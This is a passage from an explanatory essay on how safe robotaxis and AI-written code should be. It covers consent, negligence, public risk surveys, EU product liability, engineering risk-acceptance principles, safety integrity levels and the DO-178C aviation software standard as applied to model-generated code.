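Unlike passengers, who choose to ride in a robotaxi, pedestrians don't choose to share the street with one. Jonathan Slotkin doesn't address this difference in his New York Times essay, which compares robotaxis to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that road deaths amount to a plane full of people every day.

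*AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post on Schneier on Security, discusses two essays that compare self-driving cars to medical trials and reach opposite conclusions. The one opposed to the cars, by someone who co-wrote the self-driving book *Driving Intelligence*, argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial that led to so many deaths, and that a drug company can't excuse itself by saying patients would have died of cancer anyway. Several readers replied that trials count deaths in both groups and that doctors stop when the treated patients do worse. They are right about how trials work, and by that reasoning Waymo's trial should continue.

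Neither side mentions that patients in a trial agree to take part. They learn the risks first, can leave, and may benefit from the drug. A child crossing a street in Santa Monica had none of these protections.

But nobody asked pedestrians about human drivers either, and getting every pedestrian's permission is impossible. If a robotaxi is less likely to hit a pedestrian than the driver it replaces, it is hard to see what the pedestrian loses by not being asked. Consent matters more while the car's safety is unproven, because people on the street carry a risk so that the company can learn. Koopman and Widen describe this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. RAND's 10% rule avoids part of the problem, since present road users gain slightly on average, but only if the company can show that its cars are 10% better. According to the mileage calculations, showing this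 for deaths would take billions of miles of driving.

Elected governments can give a kind of consent on everyone's behalf. In 2026, according to The New Republic, New York City's mayor let Waymo's testing permit expire, and the state's governor withdrew a plan to allow driverless passenger services outside the city. Some people will disagree with such decisions, but they had a vote and can try to change them.

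Bank customers have less say. They can't tell which parts of the bank's software a model wrote, yet they carry some of the risk. The bank chose to use the model and saves on programmers, which is a reason for it to bear the losses when the code fails. The customers' lack of choice isn't a reason to ban AI-written code, since they never chose the human programmers either.

### Errors a careful maker would have prevented

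A good record doesn't excuse a careless act. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives doesn't earn "a coupon for one free homicide". If a driver with 40 spotless years runs a red light drunk and hits someone, a court may consider the record when setting the sentence but not when deciding guilt. Koopman and Widen argue that even if self-driving cars halve the death rate, one that runs a red light should get no more leniency than a human driver.

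Carelessness has a rough formula, which the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose that a scan for a common security flaw costs a team $50, and that skipping it leaves a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $1,000, so skipping the scan is negligent. The number of flaws in the average programmer's code doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does the quality of the team's other work.

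Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA, the American car safety regulator, hasn't historically considered a vehicle's overall safety record when deciding on recalls. Tesla, for example, had to recall driver-assistance software that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, because that behaviour breaks traffic law.

Strictness can lead to more deaths if a regulator grounds a safe fleet over one avoidable error, because people go back to driving themselves. But regulators have narrower remedies. California barred Waymo from freeways, where its cars kept entering closed lanes, and let them keep driving on city streets, where their record was better. A recall can also require a repair without taking the cars off the road.

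The reply that the car does less harm in total is stronger when no cheap repair exists. A maker may have taken every reasonable precaution, and the car may still occasionally kill someone in a situation that it handles worse than people do. Nobody was negligent under Hand's formula, and the lower total harm is the best argument for letting the car drive.

Koopman proposes replacing the single total with the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means setting a minimum for each thing that matters and accepting any design that meets them all. His minimums include a crash rate no worse than that of comparable human-driven vehicles, no substantial extra risk for any identifiable group, obedience to traffic rules, and no behaviour that would count as negligent in a person. A car that fails any one of them is unacceptable, however good its average safety record. But a regulator who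 adds enough minimums could keep out a car that would have prevented thousands of deaths. This drawback is minor as long as faults are cheap to fix, as most of those Koopman lists have been.

### What people say they want

In surveys, most people want more than a self-driving car that is safer than the average human driver. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, surveyed American drivers online. Most rated themselves as safer than average, and most wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they considered themselves before they would feel reasonably safe in one, buy one, or allow such cars on public roads.

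*Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), by Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, reports a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China, about which traffic risks they would accept. Half answered about human-driven cars and half about self-driving ones. Each scenario gave a death rate, such as one death per a given number of kilometres, and respondents chose one of four answers ranging from "never accept" to "fully accept". They wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Liu and his colleagues proposed treating the risk as tolerable at that level and as broadly acceptable at a hundredfold improvement on today's roads.

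The hundredfold figure is somewhat suspect. The present global death rate is about 350 times the rate that half the respondents would accept from self-driving cars. If they wanted those cars to be only four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, they must also have rejected a human death rate about 70 to 90 times below the present one. People who travel by car every day evidently don't apply that standard to their own trips, so the answers are better evidence of the gap between the risks people accept from human drivers and from self-driving cars than of the absolute level of either.

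Peng Liu and others ran four more studies in China and South Korea, reported in *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* (2020). In two of them, people again wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. In the other two, people were less willing to accept the risk from a self-driving car than from a human driver described as having the same safety record. Lower trust explained this better than stronger negative feelings did.

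In the first of three US studies in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), 1,745 people said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car or a human ride-share driver would have to be before they would ride. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer. This counts against RAND's early-release scenario, in which growth can't begin until buyers accept such cars. The typical respondent also thought that if everyone drove as they did, there would be 66% fewer accidents.

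The second study, with 896 people, used rankings instead of percentages, and the typical respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of Americans. The third tested whether correcting people's high opinion of their own driving would lower the level of safety they demanded. Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their own ranking from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and accepted less skilled human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars barely changed. Across both groups, people on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

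Newer work suggests that complaining about human drivers won't change many minds either. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) analysed a nationally representative Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of Americans said people near them were driving less safely than five years before. People who worried more about local driving had a slightly better opinion of AI as a driver, but they were also warier of AI in general, and the two nearly cancelled out. The survey shows associations at one point in time, so it can't establish that the worry caused either attitude.

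### Whether these demands are bias or reason

Shariff and colleagues call the demands biased and blame overconfidence and algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person. They warn that many people could die if drivers insist on a standard that no car meets and so keep driving themselves.

Overconfidence explains less of people's belief that they are safer than average than it seems to. Suppose ten drivers have ten crashes in total, and one reckless driver has six of them. The other nine average 0.44 crashes each, against an overall average of 1, so all nine can truthfully say they are safer than average. If everybody drove as they do, there would be 56% fewer crashes. Real crashes are probably not that concentrated, but a sober, attentive driver is right that being safer than average doesn't mean being safer than they are. This explanation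 doesn't work for the ranking question in the second study, because only half of all drivers can be in the safer half. The typical claim of 76% therefore does reflect some overconfidence.

The preference for a human driver over an equally safe car is harder to defend, but it may partly reflect doubt that the car is equally safe. An experimenter can state that two drivers are equally safe, but outside experiments the car's safety figure usually comes from the company that sells the rides. People may also suspect, correctly, that many self-driving cars can fail at once. Some distrust is sensible given this uncertainty, and it should shrink as independent evidence of safety accumulates.

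Some demands do look like plain mistakes about harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment on betrayal aversion, a special dislike of harm from something meant to protect. Participants chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They accepted nearly twice the total risk to avoid the small chance of being harmed by the vaccine. A person may make that choice for themselves, but a regulator who made it for everyone would struggle to justify it to the extra people who fell ill.

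The public's demand that self-driving cars be four to five times as safe as human drivers looks reasonable as policy because it leaves a margin for uncertainty, and it is within reach. By Waymo's own figures, its cars already meet this standard for injury crashes, but they fall short in the IIHS study of crashes serious enough to report. No fleet has yet driven enough miles to show that it meets the standard for deaths. People may also accept less safety in practice than they say they want, given how many Californians already ride in driverless cars.

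### Who answers for an error

After an ordinary crash, the blame usually falls on one driver, whose insurance pays up to its limit. A robotaxi company is responsible for every crash its cars cause. If one company's cars covered half of America's miles and killed people at half the human rate, total deaths would fall, but about 10,000 people a year would die in crashes involving its cars, and their families could all sue the same company.

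One benefit of this concentration is that a company that pays for thousands of crashes has a strong reason to fix whatever the crashes have in common, whereas a human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving.

Lawyers disagree about how to make the maker of a self-driving car pay for a crash. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which reported in 2017, wanted product liability law to govern these cases. Koopman and Widen would also let victims sue for negligence, as they can now when a human driver hits them, and would treat the maker as the responsible party. A victim could then rely on evidence that the car ran a red light, and would not have to pay experts to find the fault in its software.

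Families for Safe Streets wants victims to receive compensation without proving fault, under a scheme modelled on air travel. The self-driving company would pay automatically up to a set amount. Above that, the law would presume the company liable but let it argue otherwise. The group also wants self-driving companies to pay into a common fund, so that victims get their money while the companies argue over whose component failed. Changing Lanes supports the automatic liability but objects to the fund, because the safest company would subsidise the crashes of the most dangerous one unless contributions closely matched each company's safety record.

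Software companies have mostly avoided this kind of responsibility. The MIT License, one of the most widely used open-source licences, supplies software "as is" and disclaims liability for damage. Commercial licences usually cap what the seller will pay. These terms don't bind a stranger injured by faulty code, but the stranger still has to prove negligence, often without access to the code. If an AI agent wrote it, the stranger may also have to work out whether the developer who asked for the code, the company that released it or the company that built the model was at fault.

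### The new European liability rules

The European Union is changing this with its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

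Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning after release, its security against attack and the needs of the people it is meant for. The standard is based on the expectations of the public at large, so it doesn't change for an unusually trusting or suspicious customer.

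| | Negligence | Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| What the injured person must show | The maker took less care than a reasonable maker would | The product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires |
| Does careful work protect the maker? | Usually | Only if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time |
| Does a better average than people's protect the maker? | No, if this particular error was careless | Not by itself, though it may affect what people can expect |
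| Help with proof | Usually little | Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses |
| Can a licence exclude liability? | Often in part, for those who agreed to it | No |

The directive also covers software after its release. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect arose later, but not if it came from an update under the manufacturer's control or from a failure to supply a security update. A robotaxi company could therefore be liable for a defective update as if it had sold a defective car.

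Its coverage has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for their work. Someone whose family photographs were destroyed by an app could claim, but PocketOS could not claim for the deletion of its database, because it is a company and the data were professional. If the yoga teacher's page leaked her students' card numbers, the students could not claim under the directive for the loss of privacy or stolen money alone, although they might be able to under data-protection law.

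It is also unclear how far the directive applies to companies that make AI code generators. The company that releases a finished program is responsible for its defects, whoever or whatever wrote the code. But the directive's preamble classes source code alone as information rather than a product, so a model's maker may not be liable when the model gives a developer faulty code.

Judges have to choose a benchmark when they decide what people are entitled to expect. A European court could compare a robotaxi with an average driver, a careful driver or another company's robotaxi, though under the directive a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. If a robotaxi hits a child whom a careful driver would have avoided, the company's lawyers will cite its average safety record, and the judge will have to decide how much safety a pedestrian was entitled to expect.

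## How safety-critical industries set tolerable failure rates

Engineers who build railways, chemical plants and aircraft must set a tolerable failure rate in advance, whereas a court judges a robotaxi after it has hit someone. A tolerable failure rate is the highest rate of dangerous failure that a standard or regulator permits. Engineers commonly use four principles to choose one, and only one of these principles starts from human performance.

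### Four principles for accepting a risk

British employers must make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test goes back to a 1949 court case over a miner who died when an unsupported mine roadway collapsed. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces this law, sets the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable and usually requires no further action. Between these levels, the employer has to show that further precautions would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk justifies.

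HSE first suggested the upper limits for nuclear power stations, and concedes that they "rarely bite". Even construction workers had a risk of death of only about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000. The comparison of cost with risk therefore matters more than the limits. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* describes how inspectors of hazardous plants compare the two, valuing a prevented death at about £1 million. If a firm wants to skip a measure that costs £4 million for each death it would prevent, inspectors might agree if the risk is already close to 1 in a million. Near the upper limit they would refuse, because a firm can skip a measure at that level of risk only if it costs at least ten times its benefit. ALARP is stricter than Judge Hand's negligence formula, under which a maker is not negligent for skipping a precaution that costs more than the expected loss, and it becomes stricter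 as the risk rises.

In Britain, risk thresholds guide how a regulator assesses a risk but don't determine when a firm may stop reducing it, as Felix (2013) points out in *Who applies risk acceptance principles*, a discussion among safety engineers. Regulators can also act when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s, the public's yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took enforcement action over landlords who skipped cheap checks on gas heaters, because their tenants faced far more than the average risk.

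Human driving does badly by these limits. About 40,000 road deaths a year among 340 million Americans is a risk of 1 in 8,500, so a factory that exposed all its neighbours to the same danger would exceed HSE's limit for the public. (HSE set that limit for imposed risks, and drivers partly choose theirs.)

French railways use a principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". It uses the existing system's record as the benchmark instead of a fixed number. French law now says "at least equivalent", so the abbreviation is now GAME. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) explains how the French state's technical service for guided transport applies it to metros and trams. A new system must be at least as safe overall as existing or comparable ones, taking account of improvements in engineering practice since they were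 built.

Two of its restrictions bear directly on the argument for self-driving cars. A new tram line may save lives by taking people off more dangerous roads, but STRMTG doesn't let the builder count those lives, because it fears that this would lower the safety of every future system. The builder also can't offset a higher risk of derailments, which can kill many people at once, with fewer accidents to single pedestrians. French rail engineers therefore compare a tram with other trams, whereas the RAND model compares self-driving cars with whatever people would otherwise drive.

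The third principle, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), compares the risk from a new technology with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. In rich countries, children aged about 5 to 15 have the lowest rate, which engineers took as 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. They assumed that a person encounters up to 20 technical systems and allowed each system a twentieth of that rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. The principle comes from Germany, and the European railway standard EN 50126 gives it as an example of a principle for judging risk. Railway News' *EN 50126 RAMS Standard* (2026) dates the standard to 1999. Children's death rates have fallen since engineers chose the figure, so recalculating it now would give a stricter limit.

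Positive risk balance, the only one of the four principles designed for self-driving cars, requires an automated system to cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. Its best-known source is the BMVI Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), written for Germany's transport ministry. In its summary of the report, iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, calls automated driving "an ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. The commission's own, more cautious rule makes a positive balance a condition for licensing the cars and puts the protection of individuals ahead of all other utilitarian considerations. The principle therefore supports the third premise of the argument but not the fourth.

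### How a car maker chooses among the principles

A self-driving car can cause a crash even when every part works as designed, for example if its software mistakes a white lorry for the sky. The international standard ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers this kind of hazard.

ISO 21448 requires a maker to define what remaining risk it will accept, and according to *Risk Management Core* (2023) the choice must respect the moral views of the society where the car will be sold. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) lists the principles the standard suggests: ALARP, MEM, positive risk balance and GAMAB or GAME. Makers may also use other principles, or even a criterion without numbers, although *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that the standard's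 examples heavily favour numerical criteria.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose that a passenger rides for an hour every day at 30 mph, or about 11,000 miles a year, and treat deaths per vehicle mile as her own risk. (This overstates it, since some of the dead are pedestrians or people in other cars.) The limits then become:

| Principle | Limit | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
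| Positive risk balance | Below the American human rate | Under 1.2 |
| ALARP, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.9, and lower wherever practicable |
| MEM | 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.09 |
| ALARP, broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million a year | 0.009 |

A car that satisfies positive risk balance could have 13 times the death rate that MEM permits. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the principles as ensuring that the remaining risk is no greater than with a competent human driver or an existing system. That isn't true of MEM, which compares the car's risk with childhood mortality, or of ALARP, which compares the cost of a precaution with its benefit.

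A maker that adopts positive risk balance still has to choose a benchmark. The industry white paper that Koopman and Widen examine compares the self-driving car with an average human driver. They object that the paper's definitions give developers too much influence over what is acceptable. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, compare the self-driving car with a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. That is a harder test, since new cars with automatic braking crash less than the average car on the road.

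Once the maker has a criterion, it has to design a test for it. The standard's example is an automatic emergency brake that might stop the car for no reason and cause a rear-end crash. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the maker looks up how many miles people drive between rear-end crashes, multiplies that distance by a safety factor, and allows no more than one false stop in the resulting distance. If people had one rear-end crash every 2 million miles, a safety factor of 2 would allow one false stop every 4 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three times that distance, or 12 million miles, without a false stop.

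The same method becomes impractical for driverless cars, where testing must rule out deaths instead of needless stops. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the test driving and found none that could fully replace it. The mileage needed to measure deaths is therefore a problem both for manufacturers before launch and for outsiders who check the record later.

### How France sets a target for driverless vehicles

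France extended its railway principle to automated road transport. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2025) reproduces the legal requirement, which applies to both passenger services and freight. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) derives an engineering target from human crash records by multiplying French crash rates from 2015 to 2019 by 0.2. The reduction reflects a competent and careful driver and the European Union's goal of cutting road deaths. It happens to be close to the margin that Peng Liu's respondents in Tianjin wanted.

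| Where the vehicle drives | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| National roads | 1.27 | 0.25 |
| Other roads | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| Urban public transport | 4.57 | 0.91 |

The guide gives its rates per kilometre. The public transport figure is surprisingly high, given that STRMTG also says a service replacing professional drivers should meet a higher standard. Buses are heavy and drive on crowded streets, which probably explains their high crash rate per mile. An automated bus can therefore have over four times as many fatal crashes per mile as an automated car on ordinary roads and still meet its target.

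STRMTG also warns that these targets are averages. An operator that meets its target must still deal with any spot on its route that is unusually dangerous for the vehicle, for example by changing the road layout or keeping the vehicle away in bad weather. This requirement addresses the same weakness as the guard proposed by Families for Safe Streets, but it relies on engineers recognising the dangerous spot rather than on crash counts.

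Engineers then divide the target among the things that could go wrong. One of the guide's examples is a vehicle that runs a red light into crossing traffic. The following numbers are invented, apart from the target. At 50 km/h, the target for ordinary roads allows about 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ fatal crashes per hour. If the engineers give a tenth of this to running red lights, and another car is in the way 5% of the time, the vehicle may run a red light at most

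(6.3 × 10⁻⁹) / 0.05 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour

which is once in about 8 million hours. If seeing the light, deciding to stop and braking can fail independently, each gets a third of the allowance, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

### Safety integrity levels

Rates like this one correspond to a grade in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that works continuously, the levels permit these rates of dangerous failure:

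| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The braking function in the example would need SIL 3. Equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as a gas shutoff valve, has a separate scale based on failures per demand. Car makers mostly use a related scale from ISO 26262, with grades from A to D.

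These numbers come from hardware, where they work well. A manufacturer can run a thousand relays until some fail, calculate a rate, and fit two relays where one isn't reliable enough. IEC 61508 applies the numbers to a whole safety function, but for the software inside it the standard lists design, review and testing methods that become more demanding with each safety integrity level. Similarly, the French guide has engineers calculate a rate for random failures of electronic parts, but handles software failures with organisational requirements.

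### Aviation's target and human driving

The strictest well-known target comes from aviation. The rules for large airliners require any failure that would be catastrophic, meaning that it would probably destroy the aircraft and kill those aboard, to have a probability below about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. No single failure may cause one. Regulators derived the number from the accident record of earlier aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and shared the rate among them:

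10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹

The rail industry uses the same figure. According to STRMTG, EN 50126 gives 10⁻⁹ per operating hour as its example for functional failures that could have catastrophic consequences.

Human driving looks dreadful beside it. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, which at an average of 30 mph is

1.2 × 10⁻⁸ × 30 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

or 360 times the aviation figure. If a machine failed this often, it would qualify only for SIL 2.

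The factor of 360 exaggerates the gap, because the aviation target applies to one kind of failure in one aircraft, whereas the driving figure covers every cause of death on the road. The combined limit for all 100 kinds of catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the human driving rate is less than four times that. But an airliner covers some 500 miles in an hour, so per mile the gap widens to about 60 times. The comparison is also rough because the driving figure measures actual deaths, while the aviation target is a calculation made before the aircraft enters service. A catastrophe that may kill 200 people also counts as only one event under the target.

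Aircraft designers used the safety record of earlier aircraft as a starting point, not as proof that a new one was safe enough. They divided the total tolerable failure rate among individual faults, so an engineer who finds a fault with a probability of 10⁻⁶ can't justify it by showing that the rest of the aircraft is excellent.

### Why software gets no permitted error rate

Hardware fails largely because parts wear out or break at random. Software fails because of design defects, which are the same in every copy, so adding a second computer that runs the same program doesn't protect against them.

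Software has a failure rate because the inputs that trigger a defect arrive more or less at random. The launch-interceptor programs had measurable failure rates, but it is difficult to show that a program's rate is as low as 10⁻⁹ before anyone relies on it.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. One unit would take about 114,000 years to run for 10⁹ hours, and 95% confidence requires three times as long without a single failure. Testing 1,000 units at once would still take about 340 years.

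Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different route. They asked how much confidence a period of failure-free running should add. For someone with no other knowledge of a program that has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it survives another s hours is

t / (t + s)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025) quotes a December 2025 discussion in which Strigini recalled that the hours flown before certification add almost no support to a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. An aviation regulator can see in hindsight that most airliners were safe, but it has to decide whether a new type is one of the rare exceptions before it enters service.

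Computing power has weakened part of this case. A company could now rent 100,000 processors and simulate 3 × 10⁹ hours in under three and a half years, or sooner if the simulation runs faster than real time. But simulated hours count only if strange events occur as often in the simulation as in the real world, and nobody can check that for events too rare to have been seen. Each new version of the program would also have to be tested again. Les Chambers, an engineer with long experience of such systems, argues that changing one line of code, or one parameter of a neural network, invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. He cites a single faulty firewall rule at the internet company Cloudflare, which took down a large part of the web in July 2019. His standard is too strict for a company's record as a whole, since Waymo's injury rate has stayed low through many updates.

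Some regulators do put a number on software, as a ceiling on what an engineer may claim. Guidance from 1992 on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, accepts at best a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 each time a reactor's safety software has to act. The guidance also gives an example that shows the effect of this ceiling. If a reactor's main water pumps fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system then fails once in 100,000 times, the combined event has a probability of

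1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million a year

which is the highest that the assessors accept for any one sequence of faults. With software limited to 1 in 10,000, the probability would be ten times too high. British designers therefore have to add a simpler, hardwired shutdown system that doesn't depend on the computer. If the second system fails once in 1,000 times, and for unrelated reasons, the probability falls to 1 in a billion.

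Medical device makers treat software still more cautiously. Under their software standard, IEC 62304, they must assume that a program will fail. They assign it a safety class based on how badly the failure could hurt a patient after other safeguards have acted, and the class determines how carefully they must develop the program.

### What DO-178C demands instead

Regulators in America and Europe accept a 2011 standard called DO-178C for software aboard civil aircraft. It assigns software one of five levels according to the worst thing a failure could do, rather than setting a permitted number of bugs. Each level has a list of objectives, and the developer must produce evidence of meeting them.

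| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No structural requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

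The developer must trace every system requirement to more detailed requirements and then to the code, and must link each requirement to the tests that check it. The links must work in both directions. If a reviewer finds a function that isn't linked to any requirement, the developer must justify it or remove it. This would catch a feature that an AI agent added without being asked.

Engineers write the tests from the requirements, not the code, so a test can't simply confirm whatever the program happens to do. They then measure how much of the code the tests exercised, called structural coverage. If some code wasn't exercised, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

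Level A's coverage rule can catch errors that level B's misses. For example, an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help it brake after landing, should open only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Suppose the programmer writes "or" instead of "and". Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, would still give the right results. They would also satisfy level B's rule, which requires only that the decision go both ways. Level A also requires tests that change one condition at a time. A test in which the pilot pulls the lever in the air would reveal the error, because the faulty program would open the reversers.

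Independence means that someone other than an item's author, or sometimes a tool, verifies the item. Level A requires independence for 30 objectives, because an author who misread a requirement will probably misread it again when checking.

Together, the rules in DO-178C limit many of the ways an error can go undetected, but the standard doesn't convert them into a failure rate. An engineer can't list level A software as failing once in 10⁹ hours, the way they could list a measured failure rate for a relay.

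### What this means for AI-written code

These objectives are the same whether a person or a model writes the code, so a developer who uses a model to write a function for a flight computer still needs traced requirements, tests, coverage and independent reviews. Neither a programmer's good reputation nor evidence that the model makes fewer errors than the average programmer satisfies any of the objectives.

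Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify any tool that replaces or reduces a required step if nobody verifies the tool's output. Qualification is stricter for tools that could do more damage. A tool that writes level A code nobody checks needs the highest of five qualification levels, which is about as demanding as level A itself. A tool that could only fail to detect an error needs the lowest.

Some conventional code generators have passed, including the one in Ansys's SCADE product, which turns precise diagrams into C code by fixed rules. A language model would have great difficulty passing, because its maker would need to state exactly what code the model should produce for any instruction, show how its internal parts meet that requirement, and verify each part. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, which nobody can trace to requirements. The same prompt can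 also produce different code on different days.

In practice, people have to check AI-written aircraft code as if a person had written it. This removes much of the saving, because verification usually costs more than coding. AI could still help draft tests and link them to requirements, provided someone checks the tests and links too. Kaufman and Murali's experiment, in which programmers recognised only about half of the wrong assertions, suggests this checking will be harder than it sounds.

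Other industries' rules follow the same logic. Under ISO 26262, car makers judge whether a tool could introduce an error and how likely later steps are to catch it. A tool needs no qualification if later steps would very probably catch its errors. IEC 61508 puts tools whose output ends up in the running program, such as compilers, in its most demanding class.

If a model writes code together with a machine-checked proof that the code meets its requirements, the developer can qualify the small program that checks the proof instead of the model, though the requirements themselves must still be correct. A supplement to DO-178C already lets developers replace some tests with formal methods such as these proofs.

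It is less clear whether one model may review another's work. DO-178C predates such tools, and its definition of independence refers to a different person or a tool that does an equivalent job. Even models from different companies often made the same geometry mistake in the launch-interceptor experiment, so a developer would have to show that the reviewing model doesn't repeat the first model's errors.

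### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

Recent rules are mostly about AI models that work inside a product, and much less about ordinary code that a model wrote. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no lines of code that correspond to individual requirements, and almost any input exercises nearly all of its arithmetic. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run, is therefore not very informative, so regulators look for other evidence.

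The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, covering trained models that assist or work with people in aviation systems. Conventional aircraft software still has to meet the DO-178C standard, whichever tool helped write it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 on medical devices that contain AI. It recommends that makers describe their training data, report how well the device performs for different groups of patients and plan to monitor it in use. In September 2025 the FDA completed separate guidance on software that manufacturers use in production and quality control. That guidance bases the amount of checking on the harm a failure could cause. It would cover an AI tool that sorts a factory's inspection records, but not code inside a pacemaker.

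The UN regulation on driverless systems, which countries adopted in June 2026, goes furthest beyond numerical targets. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the parallel UN technical regulation, explains that makers must present a safety case instead of meeting one fixed performance number. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) states that "safe enough" is "not just a number, it is an argument".

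According to UN News (2026), the regulation also requires audited safety management over the system's whole life, credible test environments (including simulations), and continuous monitoring on the road. Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data for the authorities. A maker could include crash statistics like Waymo's in its safety case, but they wouldn't be enough on their own.

None of these documents sets a permitted error rate for AI-written code or allows a comparison with the average programmer to replace the usual evidence.

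### Whether following a process makes code safe

Critics object that following a process doesn't show that the resulting software is safe. A developer can complete all 71 objectives and still deliver a dangerous program, and no experiment has established that level A software fails less than once in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the evidence available to developers could justify that claim.

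The Boeing 737 MAX is the critics' strongest example. Its MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single faulty sensor indicated too steep an angle, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had rated a failure of the function as less than catastrophic and had underestimated how much pilots would struggle with it. The code did what its requirements specified, so tracing the code to the requirements could not show that the requirements were wrong.

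Defenders of the rules point out that airliners have flown hundreds of millions of hours with software developed this way, and that investigators have traced very few serious accidents to code that failed to meet its requirements. They accept that the requirements themselves are the weak point, which is why aviation also requires a safety assessment of the whole aircraft. MCAS is stronger evidence of flaws in how Boeing carried out that assessment than of flaws in the rules for code.

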